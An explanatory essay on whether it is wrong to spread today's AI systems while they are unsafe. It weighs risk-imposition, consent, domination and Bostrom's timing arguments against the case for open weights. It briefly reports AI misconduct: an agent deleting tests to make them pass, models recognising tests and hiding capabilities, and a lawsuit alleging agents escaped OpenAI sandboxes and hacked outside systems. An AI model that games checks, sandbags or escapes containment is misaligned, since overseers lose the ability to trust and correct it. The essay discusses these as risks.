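# Is it wrong to spread AI systems more widely while they are unsafe?

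## What spreading AI means and which harms are at issue

The ethics of AI diffusion concerns whether it is right to bring existing AI systems to more people, uses and places while those systems still have known faults. Most of these systems are general-purpose, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which write text and computer code, answer questions, make images and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Companies sell them, governments buy them, and some charities bring them to places that the market reaches slowly. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, describes uses in healthcare, research and education. It also describes fraud, cyberattacks and leading systems that still fail at seemingly simple tasks.

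People hold roughly three views on spreading unsafe AI systems. Some would not spread them further until they are safer, others would spread them while strengthening society's defences, and a third group would hold back only the most dangerous ones. These groups can easily misunderstand each other because they have different harms in mind or because they treat two acts that can occur separately as one.

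### Developing AI and spreading it

Spreading AI here means putting existing systems to wider use, while developing it means training systems more capable than the ones that exist. Either can happen without the other. A laboratory can train a more capable model and keep it in-house, and a health ministry can put a two-year-old model into every clinic in the country without making any model more capable.

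A person can therefore oppose building more capable systems and favour spreading existing ones, or the reverse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, tie the scale of the risk to capability: a system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself, and one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. Someone who worries mainly about such risks has a reason to oppose training the next model, but need not object to a farmer asking an existing chatbot about maize blight. They might even welcome it, since people who use weak systems learn how such systems go wrong. Conversely, a person may hope that stronger models will find new medicines, trust a few laboratories to keep those models secure, and still think it reckless to give today's chatbots to lonely teenagers.

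Developing AI and spreading it affect each other. Subscriptions help pay for the next round of training, and Grey and Segerie point out that competition pressures developers to deploy systems without adequate testing. So an opponent of development cannot treat spreading as neutral, though how much this matters depends on the case. A large company's contract with a leading developer funds new models quite directly, while somebody who runs an old free model at home contributes almost nothing.

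### Who can monitor, correct or withdraw a system

AI reaches people through four main channels, and the channels differ most in what anyone can do after something goes wrong.

In a chat service, the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer can scan conversations for signs of abuse, replace a faulty model for every user at once, close an account or retire the model. Users have little power beyond the choice to stop using the service. A government that wants a change has to deal with only one company.

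A programming interface lets other companies' software send requests to the model, so a bank's help desk or a tutoring app can run on it without the customer knowing. The developer still controls the model and can cut off a client. But it sees only the requests, and contracts may limit how long it can keep them. Because the bank is the one that knows the customer, noticing harm takes information from both organisations.

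An agent is a model with permission to take actions such as sending email, changing files or spending money. The person or employer who grants the permission can narrow or revoke it, and the developer can shut the model down if it runs on the developer's machines. But an agent may take hundreds of steps before anybody reads the log, and correcting the model afterward doesn't reverse a payment it has already made.

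The last channel is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or make them install a repaired version, and users with modest skill can train the safeguards away. Almost the only oversight comes from hosting companies, which can monitor the customers they run the model for. Unlike a mistaken release through a chat service, which the developer can fix, a mistaken release of weights lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy. Releasing weights therefore spreads control over AI as well as its use. That attracts many users who run the model themselves, since no company can read their conversations or switch them off.

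Several groups face the moral choice. Developers decide which channel to release a system through and with what safeguards. Governments permit, forbid and subsidise AI systems, and are also large customers. Employers can require their staff to use a system, leaving them little choice, and charities choose on behalf of people who may have few alternatives. Individual users choose mostly for themselves, though a teacher who puts pupils' essays into a chatbot also chooses for the pupils. Other people are affected without making any choice, such as an applicant whom an automated screen rejects.

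### How many people use AI

Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems at the start of 2026. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* and its companion reports give the most regular estimate of wider use, tracking the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. Microsoft put that share at 18.8% for the second quarter of 2026, up about one point from the previous quarter, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. With some 5.3 billion people in that age group, this implies roughly a billion users.

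They live disproportionately in rich countries. In the same figures, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. The share is 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States. Microsoft had reported 27.5% for the North and 15.4% for the South in the first quarter, so the gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, which is the basis for saying that it is widening. But the ratio hardly changed, and in both quarters working-age people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as those in the South.

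These numbers are less precise than their decimals suggest. Microsoft estimates them from anonymised usage data on its own platforms, scaled up to each country's population, and where it lacks data it assigns a country its region's average. As Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) shows, many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical values. The count also covers only selected websites and apps. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that it excludes AI inside office software or company systems. It presumably also excludes models downloaded to private machines. The figures therefore cover the chat channel fairly well and the other channels much less. They also don't distinguish people who tried a chatbot once from people who use one all day.

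Practical obstacles slow the spread of AI in poor countries far more than any decision to withhold it. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people still lack the basics needed to use AI, and use is lower where people speak languages with little digital text, as in Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* points to weak electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. A charity or ministry in such a place is partly choosing between AI and other uses of the same money.

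### Four kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and Grey and Segerie use a similar scheme. Systemic risks range from mass unemployment to a government that no one can remove. Dividing them in two, for four kinds of risk in total, is useful here because wide access might weaken a monopoly on AI while making more people dependent on it.

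**Misuse** is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what exists without it.

**Malfunction** is harm from a system that does what neither its developer nor its user wanted. It may be a simple error or misalignment, where the system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. For example, a programmer tells an agent to make the failing tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests. The most extreme form is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Testing before release gives less protection than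 it used to, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

**Concentration of power** occurs when a small group accumulates economic, political or military power through its control of AI. For example, a ruling party that once needed thousands of willing informers could use software to monitor every telephone call.

**Everyday harm** comes from ordinary, lawful use. For example, a student might let a chatbot write every essay for three years and leave university unable to write one.

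These kinds of harm overlap. A criminal's instructions can set off behaviour in an agent that the criminal did not foresee either, and a firm racing for market share may neglect all of these dangers at once. Still, the kinds differ in who causes the harm and who could stop it, so one policy on spreading AI probably won't suit them all.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to compare these risks. It is a Delphi study, in which researchers collect anonymous judgements from experts, show them one another's answers and reasons, and let them revise. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. They considered 24 risks, but rated severity only in fields they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

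For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no new measures against AI risk. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

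The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe without new measures was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the average for five risks that were well above 10%.

| Risk | Kind of harm | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or malfunction | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
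| AI misalignment | Malfunction | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Worsens all four | 16.6% | 7% |

The order is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. The interval for power centralisation, for example, runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. As the drop between the columns shows, experts thought that sensible effort would cut the danger from racing by more than half, and the danger from concentrated power by much less. Two other risks also stayed above 10% with mitigation, inequality and unemployment (11%) and environmental harm (12%). The first suggests that everyday harm is not always mild, and the second fits none of the four kinds well. Overreliance and unsafe use, the everyday harm that most people will recognise, ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

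Saeri and colleagues also asked who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. Users and affected members of the public scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk. The affected public scored mostly 2 or 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities scored 4 or 5. Many technologies, including aviation, have the same split between who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but aviation has mandatory standards and liability to address it.

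The percentages are probably too high. The panel members were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and they were rating risks in their own field. Such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although for a far stricter threshold of about 800 million deaths. The study's financial threshold is low enough that a very expensive year of cybercrime could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The study's two scenarios differ in how hard people work to reduce risk, but the researchers did not specify how widely AI would be used in either. Some experts may have counted slower deployment as one of the pragmatic measures, while others may not have. The results therefore help to show which dangers deserve attention, but not how much wider use would add to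 each.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

Disagreement this wide might come from a clash of values, and if so, more evidence would not help much. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this idea on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading figures in AI. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. They then compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

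On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes and 25.7% were about forecasts. Claims about current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep up, partly because breakthroughs spread so quickly through the industry that no one keeps a decisive lead. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure allows no second attempt. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts.

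Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companionship than in the other two, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but he questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good that anyone was trying to measure.

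Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Even so, the finding is moderately encouraging, because research can narrow disputes about causes and many forecasts will eventually prove right or wrong. Some disagreements would remain even between people who agreed on what will happen. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread by themselves, which evidence can help answer, and also about what is owed to the people harmed by a change that is good on average.

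## The case against spreading: risk imposed on people who have not agreed to it

Much of the opposition to spreading unsafe AI rests on the everyday moral idea that people need a better reason to risk someone else's life than to risk their own. Philosophers call exposing another person to a chance of harm a risk imposition, whether or not the harm occurs. Most people think a drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians along the route even if the car hits nobody. The argument that applies this idea to AI has five steps.

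### The argument

1. Today's AI systems can do grave harm, and their makers cannot reliably prevent it.
2. Spreading the systems more widely makes that harm likelier or larger.
3. Many of the people at risk have not agreed to it and gain little or nothing from it.
4. It is wrong to impose such a risk without a strong justification.
5. Nobody has given a strong enough justification for spreading AI.

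If all five steps hold, it is wrong to spread these systems further. Opponents often leave the last step unstated, but without it they have shown only that people who spread AI owe everyone else a justification. A supporter of wide access may think the benefits provide one.

"Grave harm" can mean very different things, as two invented cases show. In one, ten million people use a free health chatbot, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from its bad advice. In the other, a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at biology, which adds a one-in-10,000 chance that somebody starts a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity. Each person's added risk of death is again one in a million. But in the first case, about ten of the chatbot's own users will probably die. In the second, probably nobody will die, but 80 million people who had never heard of the model might.

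### Who argues this way

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues most directly from risk imposition. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 when the essay appeared in August 2025. He grants that a new model offers a far greater benefit than saving five minutes. But he thinks Altman's duty of restraint is greater than the driver's, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked the people he puts at risk.

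Häggström does not demand zero risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström declines to give a figure, but he thinks the present risk is well into double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model had a 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The limit therefore has to apply to all releases combined, and no single company controls them all.

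Häggström claims that developers cannot reliably prevent harm because testing before release is weak. Testers cannot try every situation that users will create, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Testing is itself dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people, because testers have to use it before anyone knows that it is safe. Häggström concludes that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy. OpenAI released GPT-5 anyway, and no catastrophe followed. That is some evidence about GPT-5 but not much about its successors, since a release with a 2% chance of disaster would also usually end without one.

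In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argue against spreading powerful AI. They expect loss of control by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. They argue that spreading powerful AI gives terrorists and hostile states a means of attack. It also lets more organisations do advanced AI research, so even a model that is useless for weapons can be dangerous, and every additional group working at the frontier would have to join a halt. Barnett and Scher doubt that better defences would make open release safe, because they think some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use than to defend against.

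Barnett and Scher's point about a halt applies to models that can help with AI research, and mostly to ones that people can copy. A chatbot that answers questions about fever from a company's servers doesn't help anyone build frontier AI. Barnett and Scher also concede that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, though they think careful design would reduce the danger.

A version of this argument reached a court in November 2026. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced that the consumer group and three other nonprofits were suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition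 Law* (2026) opens by alleging that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments within OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. It also lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including the deployment of certain advanced systems. No court had ruled on the allegations by 13 November.

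If the allegations are true, they support the argument's claim about consent better than its claim about spreading. The library and the police department had not agreed to take any risk. But the agents in the July incident were running inside OpenAI, so fewer customers would probably not have prevented it. And the plaintiffs mainly want the court to freeze development, which would leave today's models with the people who already use them.

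### Consent

The simplest justification for a risk is that the person at risk agreed to it. The health chatbot's users seem to have agreed, but medical ethics requires informed consent, which means that patients understand the risk and the alternatives and are free to refuse. People who click through the terms of service rarely learn how often the chatbot errs, and the company may not know either. A person with no doctor within a day's walk has little freedom to refuse, and a parent who asks about a sick baby is deciding for someone else. Still, these are mostly reasons to test the chatbot and inform its users, and a company that withheld it to protect them would also be making a choice for them.

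Nobody at risk from the biology model has agreed to that risk, and nobody can opt out of a pandemic. But requiring everyone's consent would rule out far too much, so the lack of it doesn't by itself make the release wrong. Häggström points out that technological progress would stop if every person had a veto. Without that veto, some people will bear risks they never accepted, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks "informed consent" is then the wrong name for the procedure. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like this exists at present.

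Democratic consent gives people only limited protection. A majority can vote to endanger a minority, and people in Malawi cannot vote in American elections, though a pandemic would reach both countries. Voters could also reject Häggström's position. He cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race to superintelligence, but in a vote on ordinary chatbots, many of the roughly one billion people who use AI today would presumably choose to keep them.

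### What each person could object to

Contractualists can test whether an act is wrong without asking everyone. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks rules of general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. As Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, people may object only on behalf of a single person, so many small complaints never add up to a large one. An objection also fails if every alternative rule would burden somebody else much more. Killing Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort is therefore wrong, because none of them has a complaint as serious as his.

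Contractualists disagree about when to assess a complaint if the harm is uncertain. Endörfer illustrates the dispute with debris falling from airplanes. Ten million people who never fly live under the flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury.

"Ex ante" contractualists judge an action by each person's prospects beforehand. A one-in-a-million risk is a smaller burden than the loss of air travel would be to passengers, so flying is permissible. "Ex post" contractualists judge an action by the harm they expect to result. Somebody will almost certainly suffer a severe injury, and that person's complaint outweighs anyone's wish for a holiday, so flying is wrong unless the victims receive enough compensation.

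The health chatbot has the same numbers, but its users get the benefit as well as the risk. An ex ante contractualist would allow it as long as each user's prospects improve. An ex post contractualist expects about ten deaths and must weigh them against what the other users would lose without the chatbot. If it only saves them a trip to the clinic, the deaths weigh more. But suppose it also sends twenty people to hospital who would otherwise have died at home. Then people die with or without the chatbot, and the larger number can break the tie. Endörfer defends this reasoning with the example of ambulances. We let them ignore traffic rules, even though they sometimes kill people, because they save more. Some contractualists reject such tie-breakers.

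Neither camp clearly condemns the biology model. Ex ante contractualists consider each bystander's risk, which is one in a million, as with the debris, so researchers who would have to do without the model may have the greater complaint. Ex post contractualists may also discount the harm. Endörfer gives a harm full weight only if it is foreseeable, meaning that the chance of at least one person suffering it is close to one, and here that chance is one in 10,000. The chatbot that will kill about ten people may therefore face a stricter test than the biology model, whose release could kill 80 million.

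This happens because contractualists consider people one at a time, so they give no weight to the fact that a pandemic would harm everyone at once. One of two ways to repair the test is to apply it to general rules, as Scanlon does, because a rule that permits one such release permits many. After about 7,000 releases, a pandemic would be more likely than not. If each release carried a risk of one in a hundred, 69 would be enough.

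The other fix is to add up the deaths after all. A one-in-10,000 chance of 80 million deaths means 8,000 deaths on average, which is also Häggström's figure for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. He takes this number seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still dispute whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

### Compensation

Endörfer mainly asks what society owes to the victims of useful but risky activities. He describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. One scheme would pay 500,000 dollars to each injured person. Another would pay 50 cents in advance to everyone under the flight paths and nothing afterwards. Both are worth the same on average, so someone who judges only by prospects beforehand has no reason to prefer the payment after injury. That person should also prefer a dollar in advance to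 either scheme. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that the 50 cents had already compensated him.

A company that offers a free AI service could likewise argue that every user received something worth more than the risk, so those who are injured have no further claim. If Endörfer is right, the company should also compensate the people its chatbot injures. It could do this for many errors, such as a missed diagnosis that leaves somebody unable to work, but nobody can compensate the dead. A promise of compensation also does not make everything permissible. Endörfer gives the example of a person who aims a revolver with five loaded chambers at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and offers full compensation.

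Compensation cannot justify spreading the biology model. At 500,000 dollars for each death, a pandemic that killed 80 million people would cost 40 trillion dollars, which is more than any company could pay, and the people killed could not receive the money. Endörfer would usually prohibit an activity when nobody can compensate for its foreseeable harm, unless the activity prevents comparable harm to more people. The plaintiffs in San Francisco have asked for an injunction, which is the sensible remedy if the danger is as great as they say.

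### Risk as domination

Some complaints about risk are hard to explain in terms of harm. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether it wanted to be "part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the residents had a valid complaint even though the cars had not hurt them.

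Their explanation is domination. One party can impose the risk, the other depends on that party and cannot easily leave, and the powerful party can act as it pleases without penalty. They take the idea from republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could stop being kind. In Chandler, companies and state officials decided what risks residents would face on their own streets, and the law gave residents no say.

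Whether the health chatbot subjects anyone to domination depends on how people come to use it. Somebody who tries it out of curiosity and could see a nurse instead has little to complain about. If the clinic then replaces the nurse with the chatbot, the same person depends on a company they cannot influence. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, suggest asking who decides about an AI system's risks, who benefits and who bears them. The curious user does all three to some extent. After the nurse is replaced, the clinic and the developer decide, the clinic saves a salary and the patients bear the errors, even if the chatbot is just as accurate as before.

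Releasing the biology model is a much clearer case. Everyone on Earth would depend on one company's judgement, nobody could opt out, and the company could not take the weights back. This gives bystanders a complaint that contractualists struggle to express, and the complaint holds even if no pandemic follows.

However, a legislature can reduce domination without stopping the spread of AI, by requiring a licence, making developers liable, or giving the people at risk a right to contest a release. The objection about domination therefore supports public control of AI at least as much as keeping AI from people. It is also a poor guide to how much risk is too much. A company dominates people to some degree even if the risk it imposes at will is trivial, and an accountable government might take a reckless gamble without dominating anyone. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that domination comes in degrees,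 and they present it as one kind of wrong among several.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers sometimes answer that holding back a system would achieve nothing, because a competitor would soon release a similar one. They may mean that their release makes little difference, or that they have done nothing wrong.

The difference can be estimated. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will publish an equivalent of the biology model within six months. Releasing it today then adds at most six months of risk if a rival would have followed, and lasting risk only in the one case in ten where none would have. The added risk could be small. But the estimate is only as good as the forecast about rivals, which is believable for another competent chatbot and much less so for the first model that can do something new. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If five companies each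 release a model because they expect the other four to do so, all five will have predicted correctly, even though the outcome was not inevitable.

Häggström counts this way of thinking among the causes of the AI race and insists that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it. He likens it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. He thinks another cause is each company's belief that humanity will be better off if that company wins the race. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group tried to put AI in better hands by starting a new company, which added a competitor to the race.

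A person can do wrong by taking part in a harm even if they make no difference to it. A getaway driver is still guilty if the gang had another driver waiting. Otherwise, a gang could clear all its drivers by recruiting more of them. How serious the complicity is depends on what the helper contributes and could foresee. A company that publishes a model knowing that it helps people make pathogens has supplied a tool for an attack. A charity that installs a widely available chatbot in a rural clinic gives a terrorist nothing new, so it bears hardly any responsibility for a pandemic. It is more responsible for bad advice to the patients, because they might never have used the chatbot without the charity.

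A careful company may go further and claim that its release does good by drawing users away from a worse product. If true, this is a real reason in favour of releasing it. But the company profits from believing it, so outsiders should ask for evidence, such as how many users actually switched. Governments can hardly use this excuse, since they can regulate all the competitors in their territory at once. Häggström wants strict American regulation followed by binding international agreements, and adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world.

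### Bostrom's defence of taking the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people to worry about extinction from AI, now gives a justification for taking a very large risk of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that people are not safe without superintelligence either, since about 170,000 die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation.

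His simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence defeated ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which works out at about 1,400 more years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

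and this holds whenever x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The result depends heavily on the prize. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, his formula gives a wait of just under nine years, by which time the risk is 32%. Another year of safety work would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about two-thirds of them would otherwise have survived the launch and lived for centuries, so the extra year would lose slightly more life than it saves.

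Versions that give less weight to distant years, or assume that people dislike gambling with their lives, mostly favour longer waits. In the most realistic versions, safety researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system. Bostrom therefore often finds it best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

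One objection to the 97% figure is that the model counts only average years of life, so it treats a 97% chance that everybody dies as exactly as good as the certainty that 97% of people die. Bostrom accepts this equivalence in a footnote, where he says that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By the same reasoning, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years each, two more than now, but almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. People who care whether humanity continues should like Bostrom's gamble even less, because killing 97% of people would at least leave survivors.

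A defender can reply that killing people on purpose is worse than running a risk, and that a shared gamble treats everyone alike while a massacre creates winners and losers. Both replies are reasonable, but they appeal to intention and fairness, which are not in the model, and if those count, consent should too. The dispute resembles the one about Jeb's 50 cents, because if a fair lottery picked the victims, someone who looked only at people's prospects beforehand would see no difference between the massacre and the gamble.

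In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who already exist, considers their well-being instead of what they want, and never mentions consent. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made the related criticism that in Bostrom's version of the surgery analogy, a planner decides about the operation and the patient's preferences play no part.

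Bostrom answered in that discussion that he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct view, only as one part of a more plausible one. In the paper, he also writes that no particular policy follows from the analysis, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing work into secret or military programmes or hardening into a permanent ban. Häggström finds the restriction to existing people too convenient a defence, and fears that policymakers will use the numbers anyway. Opponents of AI should still accept Bostrom's point that delay also has victims, though he has not shown that a company may take the gamble on everyone else's behalf.

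### From developing AI to spreading it

The 1,400 years of life depend on superintelligence, and spreading today's chatbots will not deliver them. For smaller benefits, Bostrom's formula justifies much less risk. If a health chatbot added one month to a life expectancy of 40 years, the highest risk of death worth accepting for it would be about 0.2%. That is still some 2,000 times the risk assumed for the invented chatbot, so the chatbot would easily be worth its risk if it really added the month.

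The formula rules out releasing the biology model if bystanders gain nothing from it, because their risk limit is then zero. But a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens the life of a person with 40 years left by only about 21 minutes on average. If the model led to medicines that gave everybody an extra half hour of life, the calculation would favour releasing it. The result then depends on how likely the pandemic is, and the figure of one in 10,000 was invented. So it matters a great deal whether developers have to show that a risk is small or critics have to show that it is large.

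Häggström's worry about extinction applies only partly to spreading existing systems. It concerns what a new model can do, and once millions of people use a closed model, one more user adds almost nothing to that danger. Each new user does add to the risk of deliberate misuse, because any of them could have bad intentions. The objections about consent and domination apply fully, because they concern who decides about a risk, and an old system can be forced on people as easily as a new one.

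Bostrom's advice applies to spreading AI systems more than his formula does. He recommends pausing just before full deployment, which is when spreading begins. He also notes that superintelligence may arrive through many gradual advances and deployments, and expects the same basic considerations to apply in that case. On that reading, a developer should hold back each much stronger system while testers are still learning quickly from it, even if it was right to build the system.

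Spreading existing AI could also make it easier to wait for more powerful systems. In Bostrom's models, the optimal pause is longer if fewer people are dying in the meantime. He accepts that less advanced AI might help reduce deaths, though he expects clinical trials to slow this down. People who want to delay superintelligence therefore have a reason to use existing AI in medicine.

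## The case for wide access with stronger public defences

People who favour wide access usually accept that AI can do grave harm and that its makers cannot reliably prevent it. But they doubt that restricting access would make anyone much safer. They argue that a determined attacker can get a capable model anyway, while everyone else, including those who defend against attacks, loses a useful tool. They would let AI spread and put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm. However, wide access and stronger defences are separate commitments, and the companies campaigning for access have said much less about defences.

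### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 technology companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. A week earlier, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the signatories' worry about premature restrictions was reasonable because the Trump administration had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

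The letter's economic case is that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a downloaded model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Many companies can adapt and sell the same model, which pushes prices down. Customers who hold the weights can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid being locked in to one supplier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, largely agrees with these points in a reply the company published a few days later, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

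The signatories admit that nobody can recall released weights, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. Amodei disputes their safety argument. He thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. Which side benefits more may well differ between computer viruses and biological ones.

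The signatories also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure, because one breach or hidden fault could affect everyone who relies on them. Computer worms did this kind of damage in the 2000s, when so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. But open weights do not guarantee variety, since thousands of companies may build on the same popular free model and share its flaws.

The letter's main analogy is with open-source software, which volunteers built from the 1980s onwards and which now supports most of the internet. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) points out that volunteers can give their labour, but training a large model also takes expensive hardware and energy. If open models learn largely from the outputs of closed ones, the closed developers are paying part of the bill. Models are also harder to inspect than source code, which a programmer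 can read line by line, because their weights are billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand.

### What the signatories gain

*25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes what several of the first signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and it plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and related products. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents computers to people who run open models, so it profits either way. Meta's free models make it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that mostly cannot afford to train a large model.

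About 270 organisations eventually signed, including Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined, although Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models. 吕 had attributed OpenAI's absence from the first list to its coming stock-market flotation, since cheap open models threaten the value of a company that sells closed ones. OpenAI signed that same weekend. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, then suggested that OpenAI had a commercial motive for signing, because it may not want the government to decide which models companies can offer. OpenAI's interests explain rather little about its decision if they can account for both refusing and signing.

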